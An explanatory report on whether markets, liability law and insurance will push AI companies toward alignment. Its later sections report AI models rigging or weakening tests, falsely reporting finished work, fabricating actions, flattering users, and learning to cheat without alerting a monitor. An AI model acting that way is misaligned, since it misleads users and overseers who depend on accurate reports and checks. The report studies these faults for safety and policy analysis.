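# Will the Market Solve Alignment? Commercial Incentives to Make AI Safe

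## The claim that customers and courts will make AI safe

Companies that sell artificial intelligence have commercial incentives to make it behave well, because misbehavior can reduce their profits through lost sales, lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Some people expect AI to become safe mainly because of these incentives. Suppose an AI coding assistant cannot get its code to pass a customer's tests, so it rewrites the tests until they pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure while failing its purpose. The customer ships broken software, finds out why, and buys from a competitor next time. The lost sale gives the seller a reason to fix the fault without a regulator stepping in.

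How far customers and courts can make AI safe depends on the kind of fault. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Everyday reliability is good behaviour on the tasks customers pay for and can check. An assistant can be reliable without being aligned if, for example, it avoids tampering with tests only because someone might look. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm far larger than any company could pay for, up to human extinction. The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of making a system aligned. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, complained of something similar in an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February. He said his company was under enormous commercial pressure and made things harder for itself with "all this safety stuff we do".

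Most people accept that the market rewards everyday reliability, but they disagree about whether a company that pursues reliability will also achieve alignment. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, among others, argues that commercial pressure fixes the faults customers notice and leaves the hidden ones.

### How money could reward safety

Customer demand is the most direct way the market could make AI safe. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety, and Anthropic now sells its Claude models mainly to businesses. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that customers of the software firm Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Amodei thinks business customers also give a developer better incentives than consumers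 do, since consumer apps tend to depend on advertising and so have reason to be addictive. Figures that the companies gave investors in 2025 put Anthropic's revenue from selling access to its models for use in other firms' software at $3.1 billion, against $2.9 billion for OpenAI.

It is hard to say how much of that money came from safety. Kahn himself attributes Claude's success largely to better performance on the tasks businesses care about, especially coding. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, turned to Claude because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Anthropic's former head of sales said customers want to know whether the model does what they asked, which is essentially everyday reliability. Price is also a competing concern. Most businesses were then willing to pay extra for slightly better accuracy, but Kahn warns that this could change as the models become similar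 in performance.

Courts usually impose liability after the harm has occurred. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over its use of pirated books, and a defeat at trial might have bankrupted it. The case concerned copyright, so it is weak evidence of how courts will treat a model that misbehaves. But it shows that courts can impose costs large enough to matter to an AI company, though they cannot collect more than the company owns.

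Reputation is a slower incentive and harder to measure. Amodei argues, in TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, that the way his company competes can start a "race to the top" on safety. However, companies may also be rewarded for being less candid about risk. An August article in Fortune (2026) suggested that his constant talk of danger might be part of the company's problem, even though its safety-first image reassures corporate buyers. Staff also put pressure on companies. Skilled researchers are scarce, many would rather work somewhere they think is responsible, and they sometimes leave, as Anthropic's founders did.

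Companies also fear being barred from releasing a model. A company that has spent billions on a model it isn't allowed to sell loses that money, just as it would if nobody wanted the model. This is still a commercial incentive, but a government or an alarmed public has to create it.

### What the defenders claim

Tobias Baumann, who works on preventing suffering on a vast scale, makes the argument most plainly. In *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment*, Baumann (2018) argues that strong economic incentives would push towards alignment because a powerful system that "doesn't reliably do what you want" has no economic use. He puts the chance of success at about 90%, or about 80% after allowing for thoughtful people who disagree. Incentives are only one of his reasons. He also expects AI to arrive gradually enough for engineers to fix problems as they appear, and he notes that they can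 design the system's internals however they like, need only one method that works, and face no opponent trying to stop them.

Baumann's "narrow" alignment requires only that systems behave broadly as their operators intend, with bugs that are not usually catastrophic. He does not say that the problem is easy, or that a world of obedient AI systems would be good, since many systems serving many owners could still push society in a direction nobody chose. He also expects heavy spending on the problem only once people can see that it is serious.

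The argument is weakest where it infers that a system is aligned because it does what you want. An owner can profit from a system that shares none of the owner's aims, as long as rewards and penalties make it do what the owner wants, much as an employer can profit from a worker who is there only for the wages. The arrangement remains profitable until the system can achieve its own aims without the owner.

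In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a household robot that cooks the cat for dinner because it does not realise that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. He writes that one such robot would put the domestic robot industry out of business. He offers this as a practical reason to think that his research programme, in which machines learn what people value by watching them, might work. He does not predict that the market will control superintelligent machines, and the same essay calls for a fundamental reorientation of AI research. In slides for a January 2017 conference, Russell (2017) listed "strong economic incentives" among his reasons for optimism and followed them with reasons for pessimism.

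In the cat example, a careless maker ruins the careful ones as well, so each firm bears only part of the damage it can do. Russell's own comparison with nuclear power is also discouraging. He blames that industry's disappointments on too little attention to containment at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Those accidents happened even though the industry had a great deal to lose from them.

Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, based his argument in *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023) on what happened to released products. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours of racist and inflammatory remarks, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it invented academic papers. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, which in the company's internal tests was 82% less likely than its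 predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content. Unlike Tay and Galactica, ChatGPT stayed online, so it could make money.

These are good examples of customer demand and reputation at work, and they all involve faults that any user could find within days. Belfield does not present them as proof that the market is enough. He expected regulation to require safety testing, thought that AI still posed many unsolved technical and governance problems, and did not want companies to speed up progress in AI capabilities. He also noted that Microsoft had recently laid off its AI ethics and society team while promoting its new models, which one would not expect if his thesis were right.

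The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a similar process could catch the faults that do not show in the first week. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that organisations give a system consequential decisions only after it has done well in less critical ones. In their example, someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they trust it with anything bigger. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason that people stay in control, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense".

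Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and did well. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety outcomes and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped cause these outcomes, and they are probably right. But a big part of Cruise's trouble was that it lost its licence, which is evidence that companies have reason to fear a regulator barring their product, and weaker evidence of what passengers would have punished on their own.

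They acknowledge that markets can fail. Steamboats, mining and meatpacking had races to the bottom because companies could push the harm from poor safety onto others and buyers could not judge the danger. Social media is their recent example, because researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms have affected people, whereas a car crash is easier to trace to the car. A company might also be so large that its failure would bring down civilisation. They therefore want regulation to fill these gaps. A 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues for building society's resilience instead of imposing extraordinary restrictions.

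Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on detection keeping up with deception, which the market does not guarantee. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its probability is zero. They accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard it as an engineering problem that AI can help to detect. The paperclip robot fails its early trial because it does not try to look good. A system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass that trial and the next one, and people would trust it more each time.

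Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2023 that alignment could become the main obstacle to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Current alignment methods depend on people judging a model's behaviour, and people cannot reliably judge 100,000 lines of code too complicated to follow. Without better methods, a company could not show that its system was safe, and Aschenbrenner doubted that anyone would let it deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

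Buyers are only a small part of Aschenbrenner's argument. Most of the pressure in it comes from newspapers, employees, boards of directors, regulators and the national security establishment. His comparison was early 2020, when the United States went from ignoring covid to locking down within weeks, and he expected the reaction to AI to be just as clumsy. He thought companies were badly off track on alignment and wanted them to see a selfish reason to invest more, but he did not predict that they would solve it. He also granted in passing that the reaction depends on people widely believing in the 10%. A dangerous system that looks safe would meet no such resistance. A ban on selling a system also would not by itself stop its maker from using it in-house.

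Matthew Barnett expects customers and regulators to shape AI's values more than developers' own convictions do, because companies that ignore what customers want lose to companies that supply it. He expects products to become steadily more general, with no clear "first" AGI whose builders choose values for everyone, as many people imagine. He concedes that economies of scale in AI could shield a few firms from competition, and that a government might take over the whole business. His view is easy to mistake for support for the claim that the market will solve the technical problem of alignment, but he assumes that problem is solved and that engineers will be able to give an AI whatever values they like.

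Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, makes a more practical proposal. It asks companies to look for "alignment windfalls", investments that they expect to help align very powerful AI and also to raise profits within three to twelve months. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. By one estimate, this made up 5–20% of the total cost of an early version of GPT-3 that followed instructions, and it made models less offensive and easier to sell. Elicit's own example is its product, which breaks research tasks into small steps that a person can check. Its customers pay for accuracy, so Elicit doesn't have to pay for safety separately.

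The proposal allows that some safety measures may not pay for themselves, and it predicts that companies under competitive pressure will treat these alignment taxes as waste. Its examples include checking for systems that behave well in training and badly later, and curbing systems that gather resources and power. These faults are among the main worries about catastrophic risk, while the windfalls mostly improve things that customers can see. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, may be an exception, since the same tools could help customers find bugs and researchers catch deception.

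### How much the market would have to do

In 2026 a pseudonymous writer, Strawberry Calm, separated three claims that people tend to group together as "alignment by default". The strongest is that ordinary training techniques are enough. A weaker claim is that those techniques may fall short, but ordinary competition to sell useful, harmless products will make up the difference. The weakest is that familiar government tools, such as liability law, safety standards and audits, will also be needed. The writer estimated a 15% chance that ordinary techniques will be enough, a 30% chance that market competition will also be needed, a 20% chance that government tools will be needed as well, and a 35% chance that alignment will require something more unusual.

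The wording is conditional (the market is sufficient "given" that training is not), but the four numbers sum to 100, so they are best read as shares of the possible outcomes. That gives a 45% chance that nothing beyond techniques and markets is needed. If the numbers were conditional probabilities, the first three would leave about 48% for something more unusual, but the writer says 35%. The estimates are rough, and it is not clear why the market's share should be so large when researchers already have a strong motive, apart from sales, not to build something that kills them.

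This report classes liability under government, although some readers may count the courts as part of "the market". Aschenbrenner's argument and the Cruise case also depend on the state. Few people argue that buyers alone will make AI safe. Even the broader versions of the claim require that the company bear the cost of a fault and that someone notice the fault in time. Both conditions hold for the coding assistant, because the customer finds the rigged tests while there is still time to switch, and the seller loses the contract. Would both hold for a fault that could do catastrophic harm?

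## What economics and liability law predict

Economists have long held that companies make safe products because of pressure from buyers, courts and regulators, and much of this explanation applies to AI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set it out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while they were working at OpenAI. If markets worked well and everyone knew how much harm a product was likely to do, companies would spend as much on safety as society would want. But Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker in AI than in other industries.

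Buyers usually can't tell how safe an AI system is. Often its developers can't either, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. An overconfident company may therefore spend too little on safety without realizing it. Buyers could wait to see which systems fail, which works for a chatbot that insults people but not if the first serious failure is irreversible.

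The harm may also fall on third parties, which economists call an externality. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver, and a biased tool for predicting reoffending mainly harms defendants, who didn't choose it. Courts can make the company pay for some of this harm. Equifax, a credit-reporting firm, holds data on millions of people who never chose to deal with it. According to *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a data breach cost the firm $221.5 million in the short term, at least $575 million in settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. Equifax survived, but its losses gave other firms a good reason to look at their own security.

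Lawsuits work less well when the harm is spread thinly across many people, as when AI makes people trust online information less, because such harm is hard to trace to any one company. Lawsuits don't work at all for people who have not been born yet.

### A disaster the company cannot pay for

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so liability beyond that amount does not deter it. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. Lawfare points out that it leaves victims without full compensation and companies with too little reason to be careful. For a sense of scale, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Companies can also deliberately reduce the amount they stand to lose. Oil tanker owners often put each ship in a separate corporation, so that victims of a spill can recover little.

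Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has applied the problem to Anthropic. In his example, someone uses one of its models in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when the company is worth $800 billion. Ball concludes that a company has little incentive to avoid such a disaster if avoiding it costs real money today. Baker (2026) quotes this passage in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* and replies that the incentive is substantial but too small, and that the shortfall can be calculated.

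Much of a company's value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis, so Baker assumes that it would go bankrupt after losing $400 billion. If the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, society's expected loss is $500 million, while the company's is only $40 million. Now suppose that each $20 million spent on safety cuts the chance tenfold. If a party stands to lose L million dollars on average before any precautions, spending x million gives it a total expected cost of

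$$x + L \cdot 10^{-x/20}$$

The company should keep spending until another dollar on safety saves less than a dollar of expected loss, which happens when its own remaining expected loss falls to 20/ln 10, or about $8.7 million. It reaches that point much sooner than society would, because it counts only the damage it would have to pay for.

| | Safety spending | Remaining chance | Company's expected loss | Society's expected loss |
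|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | $0 | 1 in 10,000 | $40 million | $500 million |
| Best for the company | $13.3 million | 1 in 46,000 | $8.7 million | $109 million |
| Best for society | $35.2 million | 1 in 576,000 | $0.7 million | $8.7 million |

Another $22 million of safety spending would save society about $100 million in expected losses, but the company has no financial reason to spend it. (Baker gives society's remaining risk as $122 million, which seems to include the company's $13.3 million of spending.)

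The company leaves the disaster 12.5 times as likely as society would want, because the damage is 12.5 times what the company can lose. If the damage were $50 trillion, the company would still spend $13.3 million, and the disaster would be 125 times as likely as society would want. If the initial chance of disaster were below about 1 in 46,000, the company would spend nothing.

Nobody knows how much safety $20 million buys, so these figures are not a forecast of anyone's budget. Baker also considers the case where spending that regulators force on a company is only half as effective as spending it chooses. Society would then have to pay more and accept more remaining risk. The model also leaves out safety work that pays for itself by making a product more reliable. But for dangers that customers never see, the gap is probably real, and it grows with the size of the disaster.

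### Pricing extinction

In the most extreme case, nobody survives to sue. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh argues that markets reward companies far more for building powerful AI than for making it safe. A developer keeps the profits from a more capable model, but most of the benefits of its safety work go to others, including its rivals. Governments have a similar problem, since each can hope that another country will pay for the safeguards. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter *Import AI 459*, welcomed the lecture as a serving politician's attempt to put a price on the risk.

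Leigh takes his main numbers from Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts with the value that US agencies place on preventing a death, which is about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American economic output per head. How much society should actually spend depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's model, if s is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, then

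$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{risk} \times \text{value of life}$$

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. If we cautiously assume an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180 years, their product is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income.

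In his fuller baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the best level averages above 8%, and in most cases at least 1% is justified. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these figures. In some scenarios spending is not worthwhile, mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. The results depend heavily on guesses about both, but those guesses would have to be quite optimistic to justify spending almost nothing.

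### Owners would die too

Human extinction would kill a company's owners too, so even a selfish owner has a reason to prevent it, whether or not a court could ever impose a penalty. The judgment-proof problem rests on the assumption that owners can lose only their investment, which is false in this case. Askell and colleagues accept that disasters which also hurt the company are not pure externalities, but warn that companies may still give these disasters too little weight.

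Jones's method suggests that the people who own and run an AI company bear little of the risk it creates. Suppose there are 10,000 of them. At $10 million a life, a 1% chance of death costs them $1 billion in total. The same risk costs 340 million Americans $34 trillion, before counting anyone abroad. Some founders surely value their lives at much more than $10 million, but even someone who put the figure at $1 billion would accept a 1% chance of death in return for anything over $10 million, and a successful AI company can make its founders far richer than that. The danger also can't deter founders who don't believe in it, and those who think it negligible are the most likely to go ahead.

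Rivals weaken the incentive further. An owner might think that their company's system has a 1% chance of killing everyone and that a competitor's would have a 2% chance. If only one will be built, building their own seems safer to the owner. The competitor may believe the same with the numbers reversed. Askell and colleagues note that a company could even release a system it considered worse than having no system if it expected a rival's to be worse still. Fear of death would give owners a better reason for restraint if the companies could stop together.

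### The race between companies

Competition can reduce safety spending even when the danger is much less extreme. In the race that Askell and colleagues describe, the first company to build a new kind of system gets the largest reward. A company that cuts back on safety testing moves faster and gets ahead of its rivals, so they have a reason to cut back as well. The companies may all finish in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems.

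Baker's numbers imply that a company could justify only a short delay on financial grounds. Suppose a new model earns $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, and sales lost to a delay never come back. A company with an expected loss of $40 million would lose money by delaying the model two days, even if the delay removed the danger completely. Society's expected loss of $500 million would justify a delay of up to 18 days, ignoring what users lose in the meantime.

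The race depends on an advantage to coming first, which Askell and colleagues admit may not exist. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. Drug companies also gain from being early, yet they don't generally compete by selling untested drugs. Askell and colleagues think this is mostly because regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive for them. AI companies could also agree to maintain certain standards, which is easier when they trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating and lose little if someone cheats.

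### Competition to hand over control

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks competition would be dangerous even if companies solved alignment. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), he criticises OpenAI for assuming that AI can remain a "mere tool" that people direct. One firm might have an employee approve each supply-chain decision its AI makes, while a competitor lets its AI act alone. Once the employee no longer improves the decisions, the approvals only add cost and delay, and the first firm will probably drop them to keep up. If the same thing happens in banks, armies and governments, people could gradually lose control of their societies, even if every AI does what its user asks.

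Liability law does little to address this problem, because nobody has sold a defective product and no single handover injures anyone who could sue. The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that poorly controlled AI makes no business sense doesn't address it either, because each firm is satisfied with how its own AI behaves.

Mowshowitz's case is weakest where it moves from many sensible local decisions to an irreversible loss of control. People often notice the side effects of new technology and change the rules, and aligned AI could help them do so. Mowshowitz agrees that such coordination is the only hope but thinks it might be close to impossible. He doesn't say how quickly people would lose control, and his argument would matter much less if human judgment kept improving AI's decisions in the most important jobs.

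### What the law covers now

As of December 2026, liability law is better suited to ordinary injuries than to catastrophes. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide could go ahead. The ruling came before trial and didn't decide whether the company was liable. That November, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), seven families sued frontier AI developers, alleging that the developers' chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. These cases could change how companies treat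 vulnerable users, but they concern identifiable victims and sums that a large developer can pay.

American lawyers disagree about whether victims should have to prove that a developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, has drafted a model bill that would make developers strictly liable, so they would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the developer has the evidence, and that developers use contracts to pass liability on to smaller firms that can't test or fix the model.

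The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan has argued in the Yale Journal on Regulation that negligence is flexible enough for systems with so many uses and takes better account of the benefits that AI brings to people other than its developer. The institute's point about evidence seems strong, but neither rule raises the limit on what a company can pay.

### Making the threat larger

Several proposals try to get around that limit. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, proposes using tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. Courts would award punitive damages after near-disasters. If an AI system caused a small harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would pay for the larger risk it took as well as for the actual damage.

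In Baker's example, the damage exceeds what the company could pay by $4.6 trillion. If near-disasters are 100 times as likely as the disaster, a penalty of $46 billion for each near-disaster would make up the difference, and the company could afford it. If they are only ten times as likely, the penalty would have to be $460 billion, which would bankrupt the company before it had paid in full. The plan therefore works only if near-disasters are far more likely than the disaster, and a system that hid its aims until it could succeed might cause none beforehand. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm, so penalties this large would be hard to impose after a small accident.

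Lawsuits can also discourage companies from investigating risks, because documenting a risk creates evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds liability inadequate for frontier AI and in some respects perverse. This especially worries him because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to investigate before harm occurs.

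Another proposal is shared residual liability, in which other AI companies pay whatever the responsible one cannot. Five companies that could each lose $400 billion could cover $2 trillion of Baker's $5 trillion disaster. Each would have a strong reason to watch its rivals and complain about reckless behaviour, though careful companies would also have to pay for disasters they did not cause. The company that caused the disaster would still lose at most $400 billion, so it would have more reason to be careful only if the others could force it to change.

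A government could instead promise to cover the losses above $400 billion and charge each company a fee based on its risk. With no precautions, a fair fee in Baker's example would be $460 million. If the company spent $35.2 million on safety, the fee would fall to about $8 million. The company would choose the level of safety spending that is best for society, because the fee makes it pay for the rest of the expected damage. But to set the fee, someone has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. A flat fee would be easier to set, but it would give the company no reason to reduce the risk.

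Private insurers face the same problem, and many are wary of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits and pools liability for nuclear accidents. AI Frontiers prefers catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds put up money in advance, so it is available if a specified disaster happens. Because they would then lose it, they would want a higher return for backing a riskier developer. But raising enough to cover trillions in damage would be difficult, and after an extinction there would be nobody to pay. For the worst risks, insurance can help only by making dangerous work more expensive beforehand.

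### Ball's alternative

Dean Ball doubts that tort law can do this job. He has pointed to research questioning whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies take precautions at all, and he doesn't want judges and juries to decide highly technical matters. Though hardly an enthusiast for regulation, he writes in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (May 2026) that markets and liability often deal poorly with catastrophic risks and that deliberate regulation is often necessary. He later joined OpenAI, where he is building a policy team (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

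Ball worries that a government with sole power over releases would keep the best models for itself or use the power against political opponents. He would rather have the government license private organisations to check developers' safety claims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, would have protected developers who volunteered for certification from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. That protection would remove some of the financial pressure from liability, so certification would have to do more for safety than the lawsuits it replaced.

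In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) objects that the verifiers would depend on fees from the companies they assess, much as credit-rating agencies did. Ball expects philanthropists without a stake in the companies to provide significant funding, which would help if they did. Stout would prefer clear rules against specific kinds of misuse, perhaps with identity checks for access to the most dangerous capabilities. Those rules could make a cyberattack like the one in Ball's example less likely, but they would do little about a misaligned model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favour regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. This approach could in principle also cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

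## Which model faults get fixed and which persist

If companies respond to losses they would actually suffer, they should first fix the faults in AI models that annoy paying customers. One such fault is reward hacking, as when a coding assistant rigs a test. The seller can afford the damage, so the judgment-proof problem does not arise. Reward hacking is therefore a good case for studying how well the threat of lost sales, along with some concern for reputation, gets companies to fix faults.

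### Why punishing cheating might hide it

In *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (2025), Mowshowitz accepts much of the commercial argument. The piece is about o3, an OpenAI model that could carry out long tasks from a single request but often made things up. He agrees that a model that cheats on a task is no use for that task, so customers will pay for practical alignment. He thinks companies, with the possible exception of Anthropic, were spending far less on it than their own self-interest justified.

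Mowshowitz worries about how developers will fix the problem. They train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a check scores each attempt at a task and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. If rigging the check scores as well as solving the task, training reinforces the rigging too. The developer then penalises the cheats it finds, but a cheat that nobody finds still earns the full score, so the model learns to cheat in ways that escape detection. More capable models can find more of these ways. The developer sees less cheating and thinks the problem is nearly solved. Mowshowitz adds that a model that has learned not to cheat during training may still cheat when it works for a customer.

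Suppose a model cheats in 1,000 cases and the developer's checks detect 900 of them. If training removes 99% of the detectable cases and none of the others, the developer's count falls from 900 to 9, but the real number falls only to 109 because the checks still miss 100. Mowshowitz expects the number of undetected cases to grow. An optimist would expect it to shrink, because a model trained not to cheat in the detectable cases may learn not to cheat in general.

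Mowshowitz quotes an optimistic question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If developers must solve reward hacking to make models useful, wouldn't it be odd for them to succeed in all cases "except those involved in taking over the world"? Mowshowitz replies that companies will by default work hard to stop models from cheating where it does visible harm, which is weaker than what most people mean by alignment by default.

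Patel has a point that a reliable general-purpose agent must have learned something general, because it meets too many unforeseen situations for a developer to patch one at a time. But it could have learned either to do tasks properly or to avoid whatever people will catch and punish. Both lessons produce good behaviour on work that people check, but they differ when nobody can check or when the check would come too late to act on. A takeover is the extreme case of both, so an exception to good behaviour there would be less odd than it sounds.

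Penalising the visible signs of misbehaviour can leave the misbehaviour in place. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's researchers punished models for writing down plans to cheat, and the models learned to cheat without alerting the monitor. Mowshowitz's argument is weaker against a different repair, in which a developer changes the training task so that cheating never earns a reward and the model has nothing to hide. He considers closing loopholes useful, but expects a model much smarter than its developers to find ones they missed.

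Akash Wasil, who works on AI policy, made a related objection in a 2023 reply to Aschenbrenner. He thought commercial incentives would push companies to build systems that appear to do what users want. He expected this to prevent more incidents like the one that year in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users, but not to lead companies to fund research on models that deceive their developers. His objection also applies to models that are sloppy rather than deceptive, because customers can't reward companies for fixing faults that customers can't see.

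### Three faults from 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an angry opinion piece, traces the flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had not tested the update for sycophancy and released it even though some of its own experts had raised concerns.

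Concern for its reputation led the company to act quickly, but its commercial wish to please users had helped cause the fault. The withdrawal removed only the excessive flattery, and the same piece links GPT-4o to delusions and suicides among users even after the withdrawal. People who enjoy milder flattery have little reason to complain about it, and a company that removed it might lose them.

The faults in o3 were easy to spot. It told one user that it had made several phone calls in eight seconds to ask about a café's oatmeal. In an email it was drafting for another user, it included an invented claim about his activities. Yet Mowshowitz began his complaint by saying he loved o3 and used it for most of his queries. Capable models can keep their customers despite lying to them, at least until a rival offers the same ability without lying.

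Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved more like the coding assistant that rigs its tests. Mowshowitz describes it writing a test that passed whatever the code did and hiding this from the user. A common explanation is that Anthropic had trained it on tasks that were too hard for it, without guarding against answers written just to pass the tests. If so, better training tasks could remove much of the problem, and Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to build them.

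### One expert's experience in 2026

A year later the faults were harder to notice. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that when he worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the models often stopped early, reported that they had finished, and played down problems in their work.

In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running its tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new versions. In its report, it described keeping the old versions as a way to preserve compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't. On some kinds of very hard task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Greenblatt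 used other AIs as reviewers, but the write-up from the model being reviewed sometimes persuaded them. Checks he designed for the specific faults solved about 80% of one problem and half of another.

This is one expert's experience, and he warns that his use is unusual because he gives models difficult, hard-to-check work and often lets them run unsupervised for a long time. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this. It is also sometimes unclear whether a model was misaligned or just not good enough. His unusual use still matters for the commercial argument, because a company has most reason to fix the faults that its typical customers encounter.

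Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded the models for looking successful on tasks that were hard to grade. He doesn't think they were pursuing a secret plan. Such training could still become dangerous, because AI companies expect to hand over much of their alignment research to AI, and that research is exceptionally hard to check. Companies also keep the training methods that produce the best-behaved products. This favours well-behaved models, but it could also favour a model that games its training and hides this from customers.

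He gave a 70% chance that the faults he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. Both forecasts are for work about as hard for the models of that time as his work was for Opus. He thought similar faults were very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as a good answer.

How companies fix the faults matters as much as whether they do. Greenblatt sketches four routes:

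| What companies might do | What it would do for safety research |
|---|---|
| Collect good training data for AI development tasks that are fairly easy to check | Perhaps little, except where the work resembles ordinary AI development |
| Make models extremely good at easily measured goals and rely on those to drive AI development | Nothing for the work that is harder to check |
| Find better ways to supervise tasks on which people mostly agree | Help with some of it, but not enough to trust AI with all of it |
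| Find training methods whose good effects carry over to other kinds of task | Solve most or all of the problem, unless models are scheming against their developers |

Patel's hope depends on the last route. A company could make plenty of money from any of the others, and would have no commercial reason to prefer the last unless it was cheaper or produced a better product. Companies may also be tempted to fix faults by training models directly on the customers' work where they occur, but this might make matters worse. Greenblatt fears that it would teach models to pursue apparent success over longer periods and to interfere with the real world to achieve it.

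Greenblatt concludes that commercial incentives "don't solve the problem but might help a bunch". He defines them narrowly, as the incentives of a somewhat short-sighted company seeking power, and excludes anything it does specifically to prevent a later catastrophe. He also excludes public relations, outside pressure, and the effect of safety work on staff morale and recruitment. Belfield and Aschenbrenner rely heavily on some of those pressures, so his conclusion doesn't address much of their case.

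### What has improved since

Greenblatt was already sceptical about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as its best aligned model so far. Anthropic tests its models on coding tasks that have no honest solution and counts how often they fake a solution. Mythos Preview did so about 20% of the time even when the instructions clearly told it not to, a rate Greenblatt considered similar to that of earlier models.

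Anthropic called the rates slightly lower than before. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the results, gives a rate of 20.0% with those instructions, compared with 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Without them, the rate was 37.5%, compared with 45.0% for Opus 4.6. The improvement therefore seems larger than Greenblatt allowed, though a model that fakes a fifth of impossible tasks after a clear warning still needs monitoring.

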